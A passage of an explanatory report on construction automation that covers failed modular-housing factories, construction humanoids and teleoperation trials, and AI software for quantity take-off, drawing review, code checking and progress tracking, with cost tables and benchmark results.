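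HUD chose 25 building systems and tested them on nine sites, which produced nearly 4,000 homes. Mass production was to come next, but in early 1973 the Nixon administration froze federal housing subsidies. The oil crisis and a recession then removed much of the private demand. National Homes, one of the largest participants, shut its modular business in 1973, laid off a third of its employees by 1975 and stopped operating in 1979. Most of the other companies had gone bankrupt by the end of the decade.

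Rupnik and colleagues consider the programme a success because it identified workable systems and influenced the federal code for manufactured homes. That verdict is generous, since the programme was supposed to lead to mass production. Still, the factories closed because their orders disappeared, a problem that faster machines would not have solved.

### Katerra

Katerra, founded in California in 2015, tried to design buildings, make their parts and put them up within one company. It raised about $2 billion, much of it from SoftBank, and had about 8,500 employees at its peak, according to Jones and Glass in *Why Katerra's demise shouldn't deter construction's innovators*. It went bankrupt in 2021.

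Katerra partly blamed the pandemic, and the lender Greensill Capital, another SoftBank investment, had filed for insolvency that March. But Katerra had been cutting staff since 2019. The head of the Modular Building Institute said in Pro Builder's *Katerra Received $2 Billion in Funding* that the company bought smaller firms and opened expensive factories before it had mastered the different rules for modular building in each state.

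Katerra also had trouble selling its products. In a newsletter quoted by Architect Magazine's *Katerra's $2 Billion Legacy*, Potter, a former structural engineer at Katerra, wrote that architects preferred materials they already knew. An investor interviewed by Construction Dive said developers were just as attached to their usual engineers, suppliers and subcontractors. Katerra had planned its factories as if customers would buy the whole package, but many wanted only some of it or none.

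### The British factories

Britain's government began promoting factory-built homes again after an influential 2016 review told the industry to "modernise or die". In 2018 it set up Homes England, an agency that lent money directly to manufacturers. Several of them collapsed or closed within a few years.

The best-documented case is ilke Homes, a Yorkshire company that made houses from steel-framed modules. When it closed in June 2023, it claimed a £1 billion order book and 4,200 homes in its pipeline, according to The Construction Index's *Ilke Homes left behind 319m debt trail*. More than 1,000 people lost their jobs. A pipeline can include homes that the factory won't start building for years, so a large one doesn't ensure that a company can pay its current wages.

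The main Ilke Homes company owed about £320 million, of which £226 million was debt within the group that reflected its investors' losses (Prior, 2023, *Ilke Homes went under owing £320m*). It owed subcontractors and suppliers £17 million. The Stray Ferret, a local news site, gives a total of £397.95 million for three Ilke companies, but adding up debts between related companies can count the same money more than once.

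Homes England recovered £128,423 of the £68.7 million it had at stake in ilke Homes, or about 19 pence for every £100 (BLM Forum, *Homes England recovers fraction of £68.7m loan after ilke Homes collapse*, 2025). Three lenders who had put in money shortly before the collapse had a prior claim on £5 million of the £5.1 million recovered.

The insurer Legal & General closed its modular factory in 2023. TopHat, backed by the investment bank Goldman Sachs, shut down in 2024 after shelving plans for a much larger factory. Housing Today's *Lords committee wants full response before end of May* reports that three smaller firms, Beattie Passive, Lighthouse and Modulous, had already failed or started insolvency proceedings early that year. Legal & General's factory had far more funding than most start-ups, so a shortage of capital cannot explain all the failures.

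The Lords inquiry found several causes outside the factories. Government rules encouraged some housing associations to order modular homes, but too few to keep the manufacturers busy. Warranties took a long time to obtain, and insurers were reluctant to accept compliance with building regulations as sufficient. The House of Lords Built Environment Committee's *MMC sector may continue to struggle without a fresh approach* (2024) also criticises the government for spending millions without a coherent strategy or measurable aims. A £10 million task force that was supposed to work on data and standards never met.

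The committee's findings do not show that the factories would have made money with enough orders. Some may also have been inefficient, and companies that lose money have a reason to blame their customers. But if a factory never runs near capacity, no one can measure what its costs would be at that level.

### Small factories near the site

Some newer companies avoid large factories. AUAR, a London firm, assembles timber panels on site using a robot made by the Swiss company ABB, which it sends in a shipping container. Robot Today reports that this "micro-factory" can produce the shell of a house in under 12 hours and up to 180 homes a year.

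If each shell takes the full 12 hours, making 180 takes 2,160 hours, which is more than one full-time shift for a year, even without delays. If the same robot is in use for half of a 2,000-hour year, it makes about 83 shells. The figure of 180 is therefore what the factory could make if builders kept it constantly supplied with work, and the number of homes AUAR has completed would be a better measure of its progress.

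ABB also works with Cosmic, a Californian builder that set out to replace houses destroyed by the January 2025 wildfires in Los Angeles. Its mobile factory uses robots to make wall panels near the building plots. The partners announced targets of up to 70% less building time and about 30% lower costs before they had a record of finished homes. Panels alone could not cut costs by 30%, since framing makes up only about a sixth of construction costs in Lynch's survey. The rest would have to come from design, purchasing and the other trades.

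A small factory needs less money to start, can move when local demand falls, and doesn't have to ship its panels far. Promise Robotics lets builders rent factory capacity, so a builder with 30 houses to frame doesn't have to buy a plant that needs 300. As with the rented site robots, the supplier then bears the risk of idle machines.

### Would more automation have saved the earlier factories?

The case for trying again is that factories with robots no longer have to build identical houses. Earlier factories cut costs by repeating a few designs, which many customers didn't want. A robot guided by the building model can make a different panel each time, and cameras can catch a wrong dimension before the panel leaves the table. That should help factories serve customers like Katerra's, who wanted to keep their own architects and materials.

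The benefit is largest for framing, because the varied work that follows is still manual. Variety may also raise costs for other reasons. In Stehn and Jimenez's data, projects with less factory work tended to cost more per square metre, which they attribute to the extra changes clients wanted. A robot can cut an unusual wall, but someone still has to design it, check it and work out how to run the pipes through it.

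Automation can also make a fall in orders more painful. Suppose the factory in the earlier example buys robots that add $5 million a year to its fixed costs and save $15,000 of labour and other costs on each home:

| Homes per year | Cost per home without robots | Cost per home with robots |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $200,000 | $195,000 |
| 333 | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| 250 | $240,000 | $245,000 |

The robots pay for themselves only above about 333 homes a year. They lower the factory's break-even point from 400 homes a year to about 385, but if orders fall to 250, the factory loses $8.75 million a year with robots, compared with $7.5 million without them. Automation therefore makes the factory more profitable in a steady market but increases its losses during the housing market's frequent slumps.

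Two recent American failures also had advanced machinery. Diamond Age, which used robots to build houses, went into liquidation, and Mighty Buildings, which 3D-printed parts of houses, was looking for a buyer in January 2025. Robot Today argues that their technology worked but their business models were wrong, which would mean that working technology was not enough to keep either company going.

Plants that make trusses and panels face fewer difficulties. They can sell to dozens of builders, so one cancelled project doesn't leave them without work, and their customers can keep the electricians and plumbers they already use. A robot in such a plant saves part of the framing labour on each house, and the builder doesn't have to reorganise the whole project to benefit.

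## Could humanoids and other general-purpose robots do site work?

Factory-made modules still need people on site to join them, patch them and clear up, and single-task robots don't do most of that work. A general-purpose robot would switch between such jobs without new hardware for each one. Most of the interest is in humanoids, which are roughly the size and shape of a person. Companies and researchers have tried them on a few building sites, but as of early December 2026 there seems to be no published case of a humanoid doing paid site work.

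### The case for one machine with many jobs

Stairs, doorways, ladders and power tools suit human bodies, so a robot with a similar body could in principle use them unchanged. Uthai, You and colleagues make this argument in a 2026 roadmap for construction humanoids in *Scientific Reports*. *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites the roadmap for the view that humanoids may not be the best machines for every task but offer reach and mobility that no fixed or wheeled robot can match. It also cites the roadmap for the view that reliable full autonomy is not yet achievable in the noise and clutter of a real site.

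The economic argument for general-purpose robots depends on utilisation. Suppose a contractor has ten small tasks that each take 150 hours a year, and a robot's price is $50,000. If capital and maintenance come to 40% of the price a year, the robot costs $20,000 a year. That is $133 per hour of work if it can do only one of the tasks, but $13 if it can do all ten.

Kawada Technologies, a Japanese construction company, has rebuilt an older humanoid, HRP-2, and is testing it at a group company's equipment centre. The robot is meant to do jobs such as sorting and carrying the reusable parts that crews need to put up bridges. There is too little of this work to justify a dedicated machine, according to Bao Xay Dung's *Kawada Technologies advances development of humanoid robots to address labor shortages*.

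The calculation assumes that a general-purpose robot does each job about as well as a specialised one, which is doubtful for heavy or precise work. Hilti's drilling robot has a wide base and a stiff column, whereas a humanoid has to balance while pushing a drill into concrete.

A general-purpose robot doesn't need a human shape. In December 2026 the London company All3 unveiled Mantis, a four-legged robot with interchangeable tools. Modern Robotics' *All3 unveils Mantis, a four-legged building-site robot* (2026) reports that it can carry up to 100 kg and reach 4 metres. All3 designs its buildings around what the robot can do and makes the timber parts in its own factory, so Mantis should meet fewer surprises than a robot on an ordinary site. Its first commercial project, a housing development in Koblenz, Germany, is due in 2027. All3 claims that its system halves construction time, but it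 has no results from commercial sites yet.

### How a model turns pictures into movements

Many developers hope to control these robots with a vision-language-action model, an AI model that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. If the instruction is to put a trowel in a red box, the model converts the images and words into numbers, using a network that has already learned from captioned pictures what trowels and boxes look like. It then combines these numbers with the current angles of the robot's joints to produce a short series of movements, such as the positions the arm should pass through in the next half second.

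A faster controller then drives the motors towards those positions and keeps the robot upright. The cameras take new pictures and the cycle repeats, so if the trowel slips, the next movements can allow for it.

Captioned pictures can teach a model what a trowel is, but they contain no motor commands. The model learns those from demonstrations, in which a person usually steers the robot through the task while a computer records the images, the joint positions and the commands. Training adjusts the model so that, given the images, the joint positions and an instruction, its commands differ as little as possible, on average, from the person's.

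A robot that learns only by copying demonstrations has trouble recovering from mistakes. If its hand drifts slightly off course, its cameras show a scene that was not in the demonstrations, and its next movement is likely to be worse. The demonstrations therefore have to include mistakes and recoveries in many rooms, as well as runs without mistakes.

### A remote-controlled humanoid on a working site

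In 2018 HRP-5P, a humanoid robot from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, picked up a sheet of drywall, carried it to a wall and screwed it on. Today's commercial drywall robots leave this installation work to people. But HRP-5P relied on extensive modelling of its surroundings and was slow outside scripted conditions, according to Ali Pour and colleagues.

In October 2026, Ali Pour's team reported testing a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, on an active construction site. The robot had no task-level autonomy and was controlled by a seated operator, whose headset showed the view from its head. Its arms and hands copied the operator's, and foot pedals made it walk, turn and squat, with software working out the leg movements.

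In one task, the robot had to pick up a hand tool, walk about 4 metres and put the tool in a bin. In the other, it had to grip a roller and paint a sheet of paper. Two operators, one of them new to virtual reality, did each task ten times with the robot. The researchers also timed them doing the tasks by hand.

| Task | Operator | Success rate | Time with robot | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
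| Carrying a tool | New to virtual reality | 100% | 83 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Carrying a tool | Experienced | 100% | 62 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Painting | New to virtual reality | 80% | 169 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Painting | Experienced | 80% | 129 seconds | 53 seconds |

On average, carrying a tool took 72 seconds with the robot and 4 seconds by hand, while painting took 149 seconds with the robot and 47 by hand. The operator was busy the whole time the robot worked, so an hour of carrying by hand would take 18 hours of labour with the robot, and an hour of painting would take a little over three. Painting slowed down less because the robot hardly had to walk.

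The success rates are also weaker evidence than they look. Twenty successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. A painting run counted as a success if it covered at least 90% of the paper, but a paying customer would not accept a wall with 10% left unpainted. Most of the painting failures came from a poor grip on the roller. The robot's motors also overheated in long sessions.

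Teleoperation could still be useful where the work is dangerous or wears out people's backs, but the G1 is too weak for much of that work. The researchers chose tasks within its weight and grip limits.

The test was also meant to collect demonstrations. The system recorded camera images, touch-sensor readings, motor positions and commands over 40 runs, about 74 minutes in total. At 72 seconds per run, an operator could record 10,000 tool-carrying runs in 200 hours, for $10,000 in wages at $50 an hour. That is affordable for one task in one place, but the cost rises when the recordings have to cover hundreds of tools, floors and lighting conditions. A different task, such as joining pipes, needs its own set of recordings.

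### Learning from video of workers

Video of people working is far easier to collect than recordings from a robot. Liu and Liu (2026) tried to use such video in *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction*, published in August. They filmed five civil engineering students performing 30 actions three times each, including climbing stairs, carrying pipes and pushing a wheelbarrow. Motion-capture cameras recorded the students' exact movements at the same time.

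The system's first network estimates a worker's posture from the video and adapts it to the robot's proportions. The second learns by trial and error in simulation to follow those postures without falling over. A "teacher" version first learns with information that only a simulator can supply, such as the robot's exact state, and then trains a "student" version that uses only the robot's own sensors.

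Liu and Liu tested eight of the actions on a real G1 in the laboratory: signalling to traffic, pushing and dragging a wheelbarrow, carrying a load over the shoulder, and carrying a steel rod, a concrete block, wood and a pipe. Each action first had to work in a second simulator, where some attempts failed when the simulated robot lost its balance or stopped following the movement. The real robot eventually reproduced all eight.

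In simulation, the robot's joints were off by an average of 82.45 mm, compared with 87.48 mm for the best of four existing methods. That error may not matter for waving a flag, but it is about eight times the tolerance for pipe hangers. The test also used actions from the training set, so it is weak evidence of how well the robot would handle new ones.

For "carrying a concrete block", the researchers counted only the posture, because the G1's three-fingered hand could not hold a block securely. The students had carried no more than 2 kg, whereas a standard American block weighs around 16 kg. Liu and Liu acknowledge that the system doesn't model contact with tools or materials, which a video cannot measure directly.

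They also tested only single actions, but building a wall takes thousands in a row. If each action succeeded 99% of the time, even a job of 20 actions would finish without help only 82% of the time.

### Batteries, hands, safety and cost

A building site would expose other weaknesses in humanoids. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* lists four areas where they need to improve to move from pilots to widespread use: endurance, dexterity and mobility, safety near people, and cost.

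Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, compared with a shift of eight to twelve hours. Swapping batteries lets them work longer. *Leading the Pack*, a paper on humanoid batteries, describes robots from the American company Figure that worked ten-hour shifts at a BMW car factory this way. But lifting heavy loads drains the battery faster and also heats the joints and motors, which swapping batteries does not fix.

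A human hand can move in roughly 20 to 27 independent ways. Most robot hands can move in fewer, because one motor often moves several joints together. They also lack a person's sense of touch, which an electrician uses to find a screw hole behind a socket. Because of these limits, McKinsey expects early humanoids to do simple, repetitive tasks.

A two-legged robot is harder to make safe because it must constantly correct its balance, even when standing still. Most machines stop safely when the power is cut, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. The International Organization for Standardization is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, that will cover falls and predictable behaviour. Until regulators and insurers have a standard like this, contractors may have to keep humanoids away from the crews they are meant to help.

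McKinsey says a humanoid prototype typically costs $150,000 to $500,000, and that the cost must fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for humanoids to compete with human labour in most industries. Unitree already sells models for under $10,000, but they can carry almost nothing and have limited safety features.

A lower price is not enough if somebody still has to watch the robot. The table shows the cost of using a robot to replace one hour of hand work by a worker who costs $50 an hour. The costs are based on a robot that works at half a person's speed for 1,500 hours a year, with the same 40% charge for capital and maintenance.

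| Price of robot | Needs a person 10% of the time | Needs a person all the time |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $277 | $367 |
| $150,000 | $90 | $180 |
| $50,000 | $37 | $127 |
| $20,000 | $21 | $111 |

A robot that needs a full-time minder would cost $100 to use even if the robot itself were free. In the painting test, the operator's wages alone would come to about $160 for each hour of hand work replaced.

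In its article on construction, McKinsey adds a fifth gap, the lack of data from building sites. It advises companies to collect videos of workers and records of teleoperated machines, train robots in digital copies of a site, and begin real work under remote control. It suggests humanoids might first prepare tools, clean work areas, paint walls and unload trucks. It places pulling wires and installing pipes in tight spaces ten or more years later, still with a person overseeing the work.

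### Where humanoids have worked so far

The most prominent site trial is at Torch Tower in Tokyo, which will be Japan's tallest building. The contractor Shimizu uses a humanoid there to carry a camera along a set route at 1 metre per second, according to Quirke's *Japan’s Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site* (2026). Shimizu is also testing painting, but with a robot arm that learned by imitating people. decn.co.jp's *Shimizu Corp. to Full-Scale Implementation of Physical AI* (2026) says the company plans to use data from its sites to train robots for more tasks.

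A robot doesn't need hands to walk a set route with a camera, and it may not need a human shape. *McLaren Construction deploys autonomous robots on its sites* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the British contractor McLaren has chosen four-legged robots with software from FieldAI for its sites. Shimizu's trial is a better test of whether a humanoid can get around a large site than of whether it can build anything.

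Humanoids have a longer record in factories and warehouses, where the floor is flat and the task stays the same, than on construction sites. Techstrong.it reports that Figure's robot at BMW moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. Those hours equal about 125 ten-hour shifts, in a deployment that *Leading the Pack* says lasted 11 months. Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, has moved more than 100,000 containers in paid work at a warehouse. The companies have not published enough about human interventions, uptime or maintenance costs to show how much labour either robot saved.

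### Will progress in AI bring robots to sites sooner?

Forecasts have become more optimistic. In May 2025, *Are Humanoid Robots Coming Soon to the Construction Industry?* (RoboticsTomorrow, 2025) put widespread use on sites "likely a decade or more" away. By July 2026, a nearly identical article, *Humanoids on the Jobsite* (Zimmerman, 2026), had cut this to about five years. Zimmerman works for Cemex Ventures, which invests in construction start-ups. It's hard to find any measurement from a building site in those 14 months that would justify halving the estimate.

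There are better reasons to expect fast progress. Bain's *Humanoid Robots at Work* predicts that robots will do many physical tasks at or below the cost of human labour within five years, and lists construction among the industries that could adopt them. Vision and language models are improving quickly, and a robot that can already recognise rooms and tools and follow instructions should need fewer demonstrations of each task. AI can also write control software and create varied simulated sites for robots to train in.

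Funding and competition should also lower hardware prices. Companies launched more than 35 new humanoid models in China in 2024. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* reports a $138 billion Chinese state fund for AI, robotics and other advanced technology.

One reason to expect slower progress is the lack of training data. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but nobody has a comparable store of recordings of hands fitting pipes, including the forces they apply. Excavator data is easier to collect because operators, unlike plumbers, work through levers whose movements can be recorded during normal work. Hitachi is training excavator software on operators' lever movements, camera footage and work instructions, according to Construction Digital's *Hitachi’s Physical AI Project Focusing on Excavators*.

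Better AI does little to speed up the parts of development that have to happen in the physical world. Suppose a useful site humanoid is ten years away, with four years of software work followed by six of building hardware, testing it on sites and getting it certified. If AI made the software work ten times as fast, the robot would still be 6.4 years away. Bain's *Humanoid Robots* (2026) similarly describes intelligence and perception as advancing quickly while power systems and sensors lag. AI may also help engineers design better motors and batteries, but robots would still need many hours on real sites to expose rare failures.

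Rapid progress in AI is therefore a good reason to expect robots to understand a foreman's instructions, but a weaker reason to expect them to work a full shift. It could still let robots take on simple carrying and cleaning several years sooner, since they can do this work slowly and mistakes have minor consequences.

One way to help settle the disagreement is to measure how many new demonstrations a robot needs to learn an unfamiliar task, and how well it then performs in a building that supplied none of its training data. If the number of demonstrations falls sharply with each new model, better AI is making up for scarce data. If every trade task still takes thousands, data will remain a bottleneck.

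Another measure is how many minutes of human help the robot needs per hour on a working site, together with its output over a whole shift, including time spent charging and cooling down. The G1 needed 60 minutes of help an hour. A robot that works at half a person's speed saves labour only if it needs fewer than 30.

Safety will take longer to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a robot has a dangerous fall less than once in 10,000 hours, its maker would need about 30,000 hours of operation without one. Fifteen robots working full time could log those hours in a year, but the count would have to restart after any major change to their hardware or balance software.

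## Which planning and inspection tasks can AI software do?

AI software has spread further in construction offices than robots have on sites, partly because people can correct its mistakes before they do harm. If a program miscounts the doors on a drawing, an estimator can fix the number before anyone orders them. A humanoid that falls over can injure someone, so its maker needs tens of thousands of hours of testing. AI software can draft a list of materials from drawings or estimate progress from photographs, but it is much worse at judging whether a product meets its specification. It mostly saves time for estimators and engineers, not site crews.

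### From drawings to a list of materials

Before a contractor can bid, an estimator has to work out how much concrete, timber, drywall and other materials the building needs. This job, known as quantity take-off, includes calculating quantities that the plans don't show. A plan may show a 20-foot wall but not the 16 studs it needs, one every 16 inches plus one at the end. It also shows a sloping roof as if it were flat. If the roof rises 6 inches for every 12 inches across, its true area is about 12% larger than its area on the plan.

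*Handoff-H1* (Chicelli, Alves and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that does take-offs for houses. It turns a PDF of the drawings into a list of materials with quantities and units. Vision models find the rooms, walls, doors and fixtures on each sheet and read the dimensions and scale. The software combines these with the written notes and a database of building conventions, such as stud spacing, and resolves conflicts between them. AI agents then work out the quantities trade by trade, and the system checks the results for missing items and implausible numbers.

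That final pass is also automated, so an estimator should check the list before pricing it. The estimator should check the scale of each sheet especially carefully, because a wrong scale makes every length measured from that sheet wrong.

Employees of the company that sells the system tested it on ten sets of house drawings containing 1,348 main materials. The reference answers were take-offs that both independent estimators and the company's own experts had accepted. The last column is the product of the first two, which is roughly the share of all the materials that each method got right.

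| Method | Materials found | Quantity within 25%, if found | Found and within 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff-H1 | 86% | 79% | 68% |
| Professional estimators | 66% | 88% | 58% |
| Best general-purpose model, Claude Fable 5 | 77% | 53% | 41% |

The estimators measured more accurately than the software but missed more materials. The company's combined score was 81.6 for the software and 77.6 for the estimators, with 40% of the weight given to finding materials. If that weight were 20%, the estimators would score slightly higher. They were also much better at siding, while the software was much better at drywall.

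A tolerance of 25% is generous. Framing costs about $71,000 in Lynch's survey of new houses, so a builder who underestimated all of it by 25% would be about $18,000 short. Errors in separate items partly cancel out, but not if they share a cause, such as a misread scale. In the software's lists, about a third of the materials were missing, wrongly specified or off by more than 25%, which is too many for a builder to bid from the lists without checking them.

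A draft cost estimate from software can save time even when an estimator has to review it. *Integrated 4D/5D Digital-Twin Framework for Cost Estimation and Probabilistic Schedule Control* (2025) describes software that matched quantities to cost data for a mid-rise building in Texas and gave each match a confidence score for an estimator to review. Estimating hours fell by 43% on average. In the construction-documents phase, they fell from 352 to 199, which saves about $7,700 at $50 an hour. The result comes from one building, and the saving is small compared with the cost of constructing it.

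The saving matters more to a contractor who wins one bid in ten, because each job won has to cover the cost of ten estimates. But if competitors buy the same software and bid more often too, everyone wins a smaller share of their bids. Omissions are especially dangerous in bidding, since the lowest bid may be low because the bidder forgot something.

### How well do AI models read drawings?

Four sets of tests published in 2026 give very different impressions of what AI can do. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) asked models to count doors and windows on 120 floor plans and answer questions about other drawings. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 196 tasks on real project documents, some with errors planted by experts. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked open questions about large, crowded sheets. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng,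 Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on bridge and tunnel drawings and also asked them to produce new drawings.

| Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text on drawings | Up to 95% correct | Kondratenko and colleagues, January |
| Counting doors and windows exactly | Often 40 to 55% | Kondratenko and colleagues, January |
| Comparing the sheet index with the sheets | Up to 98 points out of 100 | Mankodiya and colleagues, March |
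| Reviewing suppliers' documents | Up to 23 points out of 100 | Mankodiya and colleagues, March |
| Open questions on architectural sheets | Up to 49% | Li and colleagues, October |
| Questions on single bridge and tunnel sheets | Up to 93% | Zheng and colleagues, November |
| Recalculating values after a design change | Up to 49% | Zheng and colleagues, November |

Some of the low scores are probably out of date. The best model in Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly answered 72% of the single-sheet questions about bridges and tunnels, while the newer GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 93%. The questions were multiple-choice, but a random guess had only a 1 in 56 chance of being right.

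In the March tests, the agents were bad at following the line that connects a note to the part it describes. They scored 5% on planted errors that required following the line, compared with almost 100% on errors that could be found from the text alone. GPT-6 Astra seems to be better at this kind of problem, since it scored at least 87% on every type of question that required linking a printed value to the right object.

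Changing a design remains difficult even for the newest models. In one task, a reinforcing bar in a bridge support had to be lengthened from 3,430 to 5,042 mm. GPT-6 Astra got that bar right but did not account for the new support's skew, so it drew another bar at 7,902 mm instead of 8,712 mm and got the totals wrong. Across the 19 design tasks, its drawings scored six points lower on average than the unchanged originals would have. Contractors receive revised drawings throughout a project, and an error like this would carry over into the steel order.

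### Checking products and building codes

Before installing a product, a subcontractor usually sends the design team a submittal, a set of documents meant to show that the product meets the specification. The reviewer finds each requirement, finds the matching value in the submittal and decides whether any difference matters. Mankodiya and colleagues' agents did badly at this mainly because they reported too many problems that did not exist.

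Code checking is similar, except that the requirements come from building regulations. Older programs apply fixed rules to a building information model, which already stores details such as a door's width. With a PDF, the software first has to find the door and read its width. Language models can turn regulations into computer-readable rules, but Kondratenko and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the models are not reliable enough to judge compliance on their own.

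In *Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents*, Mushkani, Bérard and Koseki (2026) tested four AI models on 40 checking tasks. On average, the models passed 41 to 52% of the defective cases and rejected 29 to 35% of the sound ones, depending on how the researchers selected the page images.

With those error rates, the software would be a poor filter on a real project, where most items are sound. Suppose an engineer has 200 items to review, ten of them defective. Even at the lower rates, the software would reject six defective items and about 56 sound ones. An engineer who reviewed only those 62 or so would miss the other four defects. The software would be safer as a second check after the engineer's own review.

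The models saw at most four images and twelve text extracts per task, so a system that could search all the documents might do better. The test also predates GPT-6. The models usually repeated their answers even when they were wrong, so running the same check again would not have exposed most of the mistakes.

### From site photographs to a progress report

A general contractor needs to know how much of each trade's work is finished, because payments and the next crew's start date depend on it. Site staff still do most of this tracking by inspection, according to *Progress Monitoring of Cold-Formed Steel Framing* (Ahmad, 2026). An engineer typically takes a photo or two of each room, estimates the percentage complete and later types it into a spreadsheet.

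To track progress with AI, someone walks through the building with a 360° camera. Software works out where the camera was at each moment and matches the images to the floor plan or building information model. An image-recognition program then identifies parts and the stage they have reached. The program in *Automatic Drywall Analysis for Progress Tracking and Quality Control in Construction* (2025), for example, picks out individual drywall elements. The software compares the results with the model and the schedule to calculate how complete each area is and which tasks are late.

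A person can check the software's results before they reach the project manager. OpenSpace's *How automated progress tracking improves transparency on jobsites* claims 95% accuracy for a service that includes human verification, and the company acknowledges that algorithms alone produce only estimates. The manager should also look at the work itself before paying for it, because a photograph of a pipe does not show whether it leaks.

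In *Development of advanced progress recognition algorithms for construction monitoring*, Lai, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise stages of window installation. About 91% of its detections were correct, and it made 88% of the detections it should have made. But the team built its set of 768 images largely from 347 photographs of one site and kept only about 46 for the final test, so the program might do worse on other sites. For outdoor images, where glass reflects and frames look alike, the method relies on a QR-code sticker that somebody has to attach to every window.

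Photographs are better for checking that something is there than for checking that it is in the right place. In *Agent2BIM* (Wang and García de Soto, 2026), an AI agent built a digital model of a laboratory from five 360° photographs and the width of one door. It recognised 100 of 103 parts but put only nine within 20 cm of their true position. With a short scan from a phone that measures distances by laser, it put 89 within 20 cm. A 20 cm margin is still far too large for checking the positions of pipe hangers.

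On a garage ceiling full of pipes and ducts, the agent found 11 to 43% of the parts using photographs or video and 75 to 93% using laser scans. Giving it an existing model of the building helped, but the agent sometimes copied the model's errors. This is a serious weakness for inspection, which is meant to find where the building differs from the model.

Drones and four-legged robots can collect the images on large sites, where frequent walks take too much time, according to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research*. They are most worthwhile when the route is long and somebody needs the same images every week. In Brosque and Fischer's comparison, a single scan with a four-legged robot cost more than one done by hand. Ahmad finds even fixed cameras and depth sensors hard to justify for low-budget houses.

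### How many contractors use AI software?

Surveys put the share at between about a quarter and three fifths, largely because they count different things. *Dampened Expectations* reports a survey that the Associated General Contractors (AGC) ran among its members with the software company Sage in November and December 2025. The software companies ServiceTitan and Bluebeam ran the surveys reported by ForConstructionPros and ASCE (2025).

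| Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 951 US commercial contractors (AGC and Sage) | Using AI or planning to invest more in it | 61% |
| The same contractors | Using AI for office and administrative work | 45% |
| The same contractors | Using AI for estimating | 23% |
| More than 1,000 leaders in commercial contracting (ServiceTitan) | Applying AI to cost estimating | 24% |
| The same leaders | Applying AI to bid management | 22% |
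| 1,000 architecture, engineering and construction professionals worldwide (Bluebeam) | Using AI in their operations | 27% |

The 61% includes firms that only plan to use AI, so it isn't the share of contractors using it. The figures for estimating are closer to each other, at slightly under a quarter, but they probably overstate use across the industry, because only 17% of the firms in the AGC survey had fewer than 20 employees, whereas the average American construction establishment has fewer than nine. None of these figures measures how often a firm uses the software, so an estimator who tried a chatbot once could count as a user.

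ServiceTitan's survey found that 38% of contractors saw measurable results from AI, up from 17% in 2025. The company sells software to contractors, so it has an interest in that result. According to Deloitte's *Engineering and construction industry outlook*, most firms use tools for particular jobs instead of automating the whole business.

### Why software is easier to try, and what holds it back

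A contractor can test take-off software on ten finished jobs, where the quantities of materials are already known, without risking a current job. Testing a drilling robot requires a site, a crew and perhaps a crane. If the software gets a number wrong, the estimator can correct it before sending the bid, but a hole drilled in the wrong place can't be undone. Software can also improve without a new machine. A firm that used GPT-5.6 Sol to read drawings could switch to GPT-6 Astra within days, but an old robot is still limited by its arm.

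Poor documents reduce this advantage. In Bluebeam's survey, 52% of respondents still used paper during design. When Chicelli and colleagues tried Bluebeam Max, an AI assistant for construction documents, it could not read scanned sheets and counted doors twice if they appeared on two sheets. When they requested a complete take-off, it either refused or prompted for the missing measurements, which is better than inventing them. The published tests tend to use cleaner documents. Li and colleagues, for instance, left out blurred and incomplete drawings.

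Some of the records a program needs don't exist. For example, if nobody photographed the pipes before the drywall went up, the program can't tell from later images where they are. Even a routine daily report needs somebody who knows what happened, because the report may become evidence in a dispute over a delay.

People also stay involved because they are responsible for errors. A contractor has to honour its bid even if the software left the roof out of the estimate, and an engineer who approves a submittal is responsible for that approval. They therefore have to check the software's work, which takes up part of the time it saves, and they need to check more carefully when an error could be more serious.

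### Does better planning save labour on site?

Keeping crews busy could save the most labour. On the average site in Shahtaheri's study, waiting, walking and personal time took up 41% of the day. If better planning removed a quarter of that, crews would need about 10% fewer hours for the same work. The drywall robot in the earlier example saved its crew about as much, but the saving from better planning would apply to every trade.

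Software could help with some of the causes. It can find the answer to a question about an unclear drawing, or catch a clash between a duct and a beam before anyone builds it. It can also revise the schedule when a task runs late, a use Deloitte describes. Frequent revision is useful because small delays add up. If five crews work one after another and each has a 90% chance of finishing on time, all five will finish on time only 59% of the time. But a new schedule can't make a busy crane available or bring a subcontractor back early from another job.

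Evidence that contractors achieve such savings is weak. A vice president at Commodore Construction said that OpenSpace's tracking made productivity problems visible at 10% completion, whereas the team previously noticed major delays and overruns only at 50%. That leaves much more time to respond, but this is a customer's account on the seller's website and includes no figure for hours saved. In the AGC survey, 32% of firms said output per worker or crew hour had risen over the past year and 24% said it had fallen, but the published results do not separate firms that use AI from those that don't. There seems to be no study comparing worker-hours on similar sites with and without planning software, so the 10% saving is only an illustration of what is possible.

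## Why are builders slow to adopt machines that work?

Layout robots, rebar-tying robots and driverless rollers are in commercial use, and on suitable jobs they cost less than a crew. Most builders still don't use them, partly because projects tend to be small and different from one another, and because the firm that pays for a robot is often not the one that gains most. Building codes, insurers and unions also slow adoption, but mainly for new materials and in particular trades.

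Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, calculate that the industry's stock of equipment and other capital grew 7.8-fold between 1950 and 2020, compared with 6.5-fold for the whole American economy. Builders kept buying machines, so a general dislike of machinery is a poor explanation for slow adoption. However, their output per worker fell for most of that period.

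### Has output per worker really fallen for 50 years?

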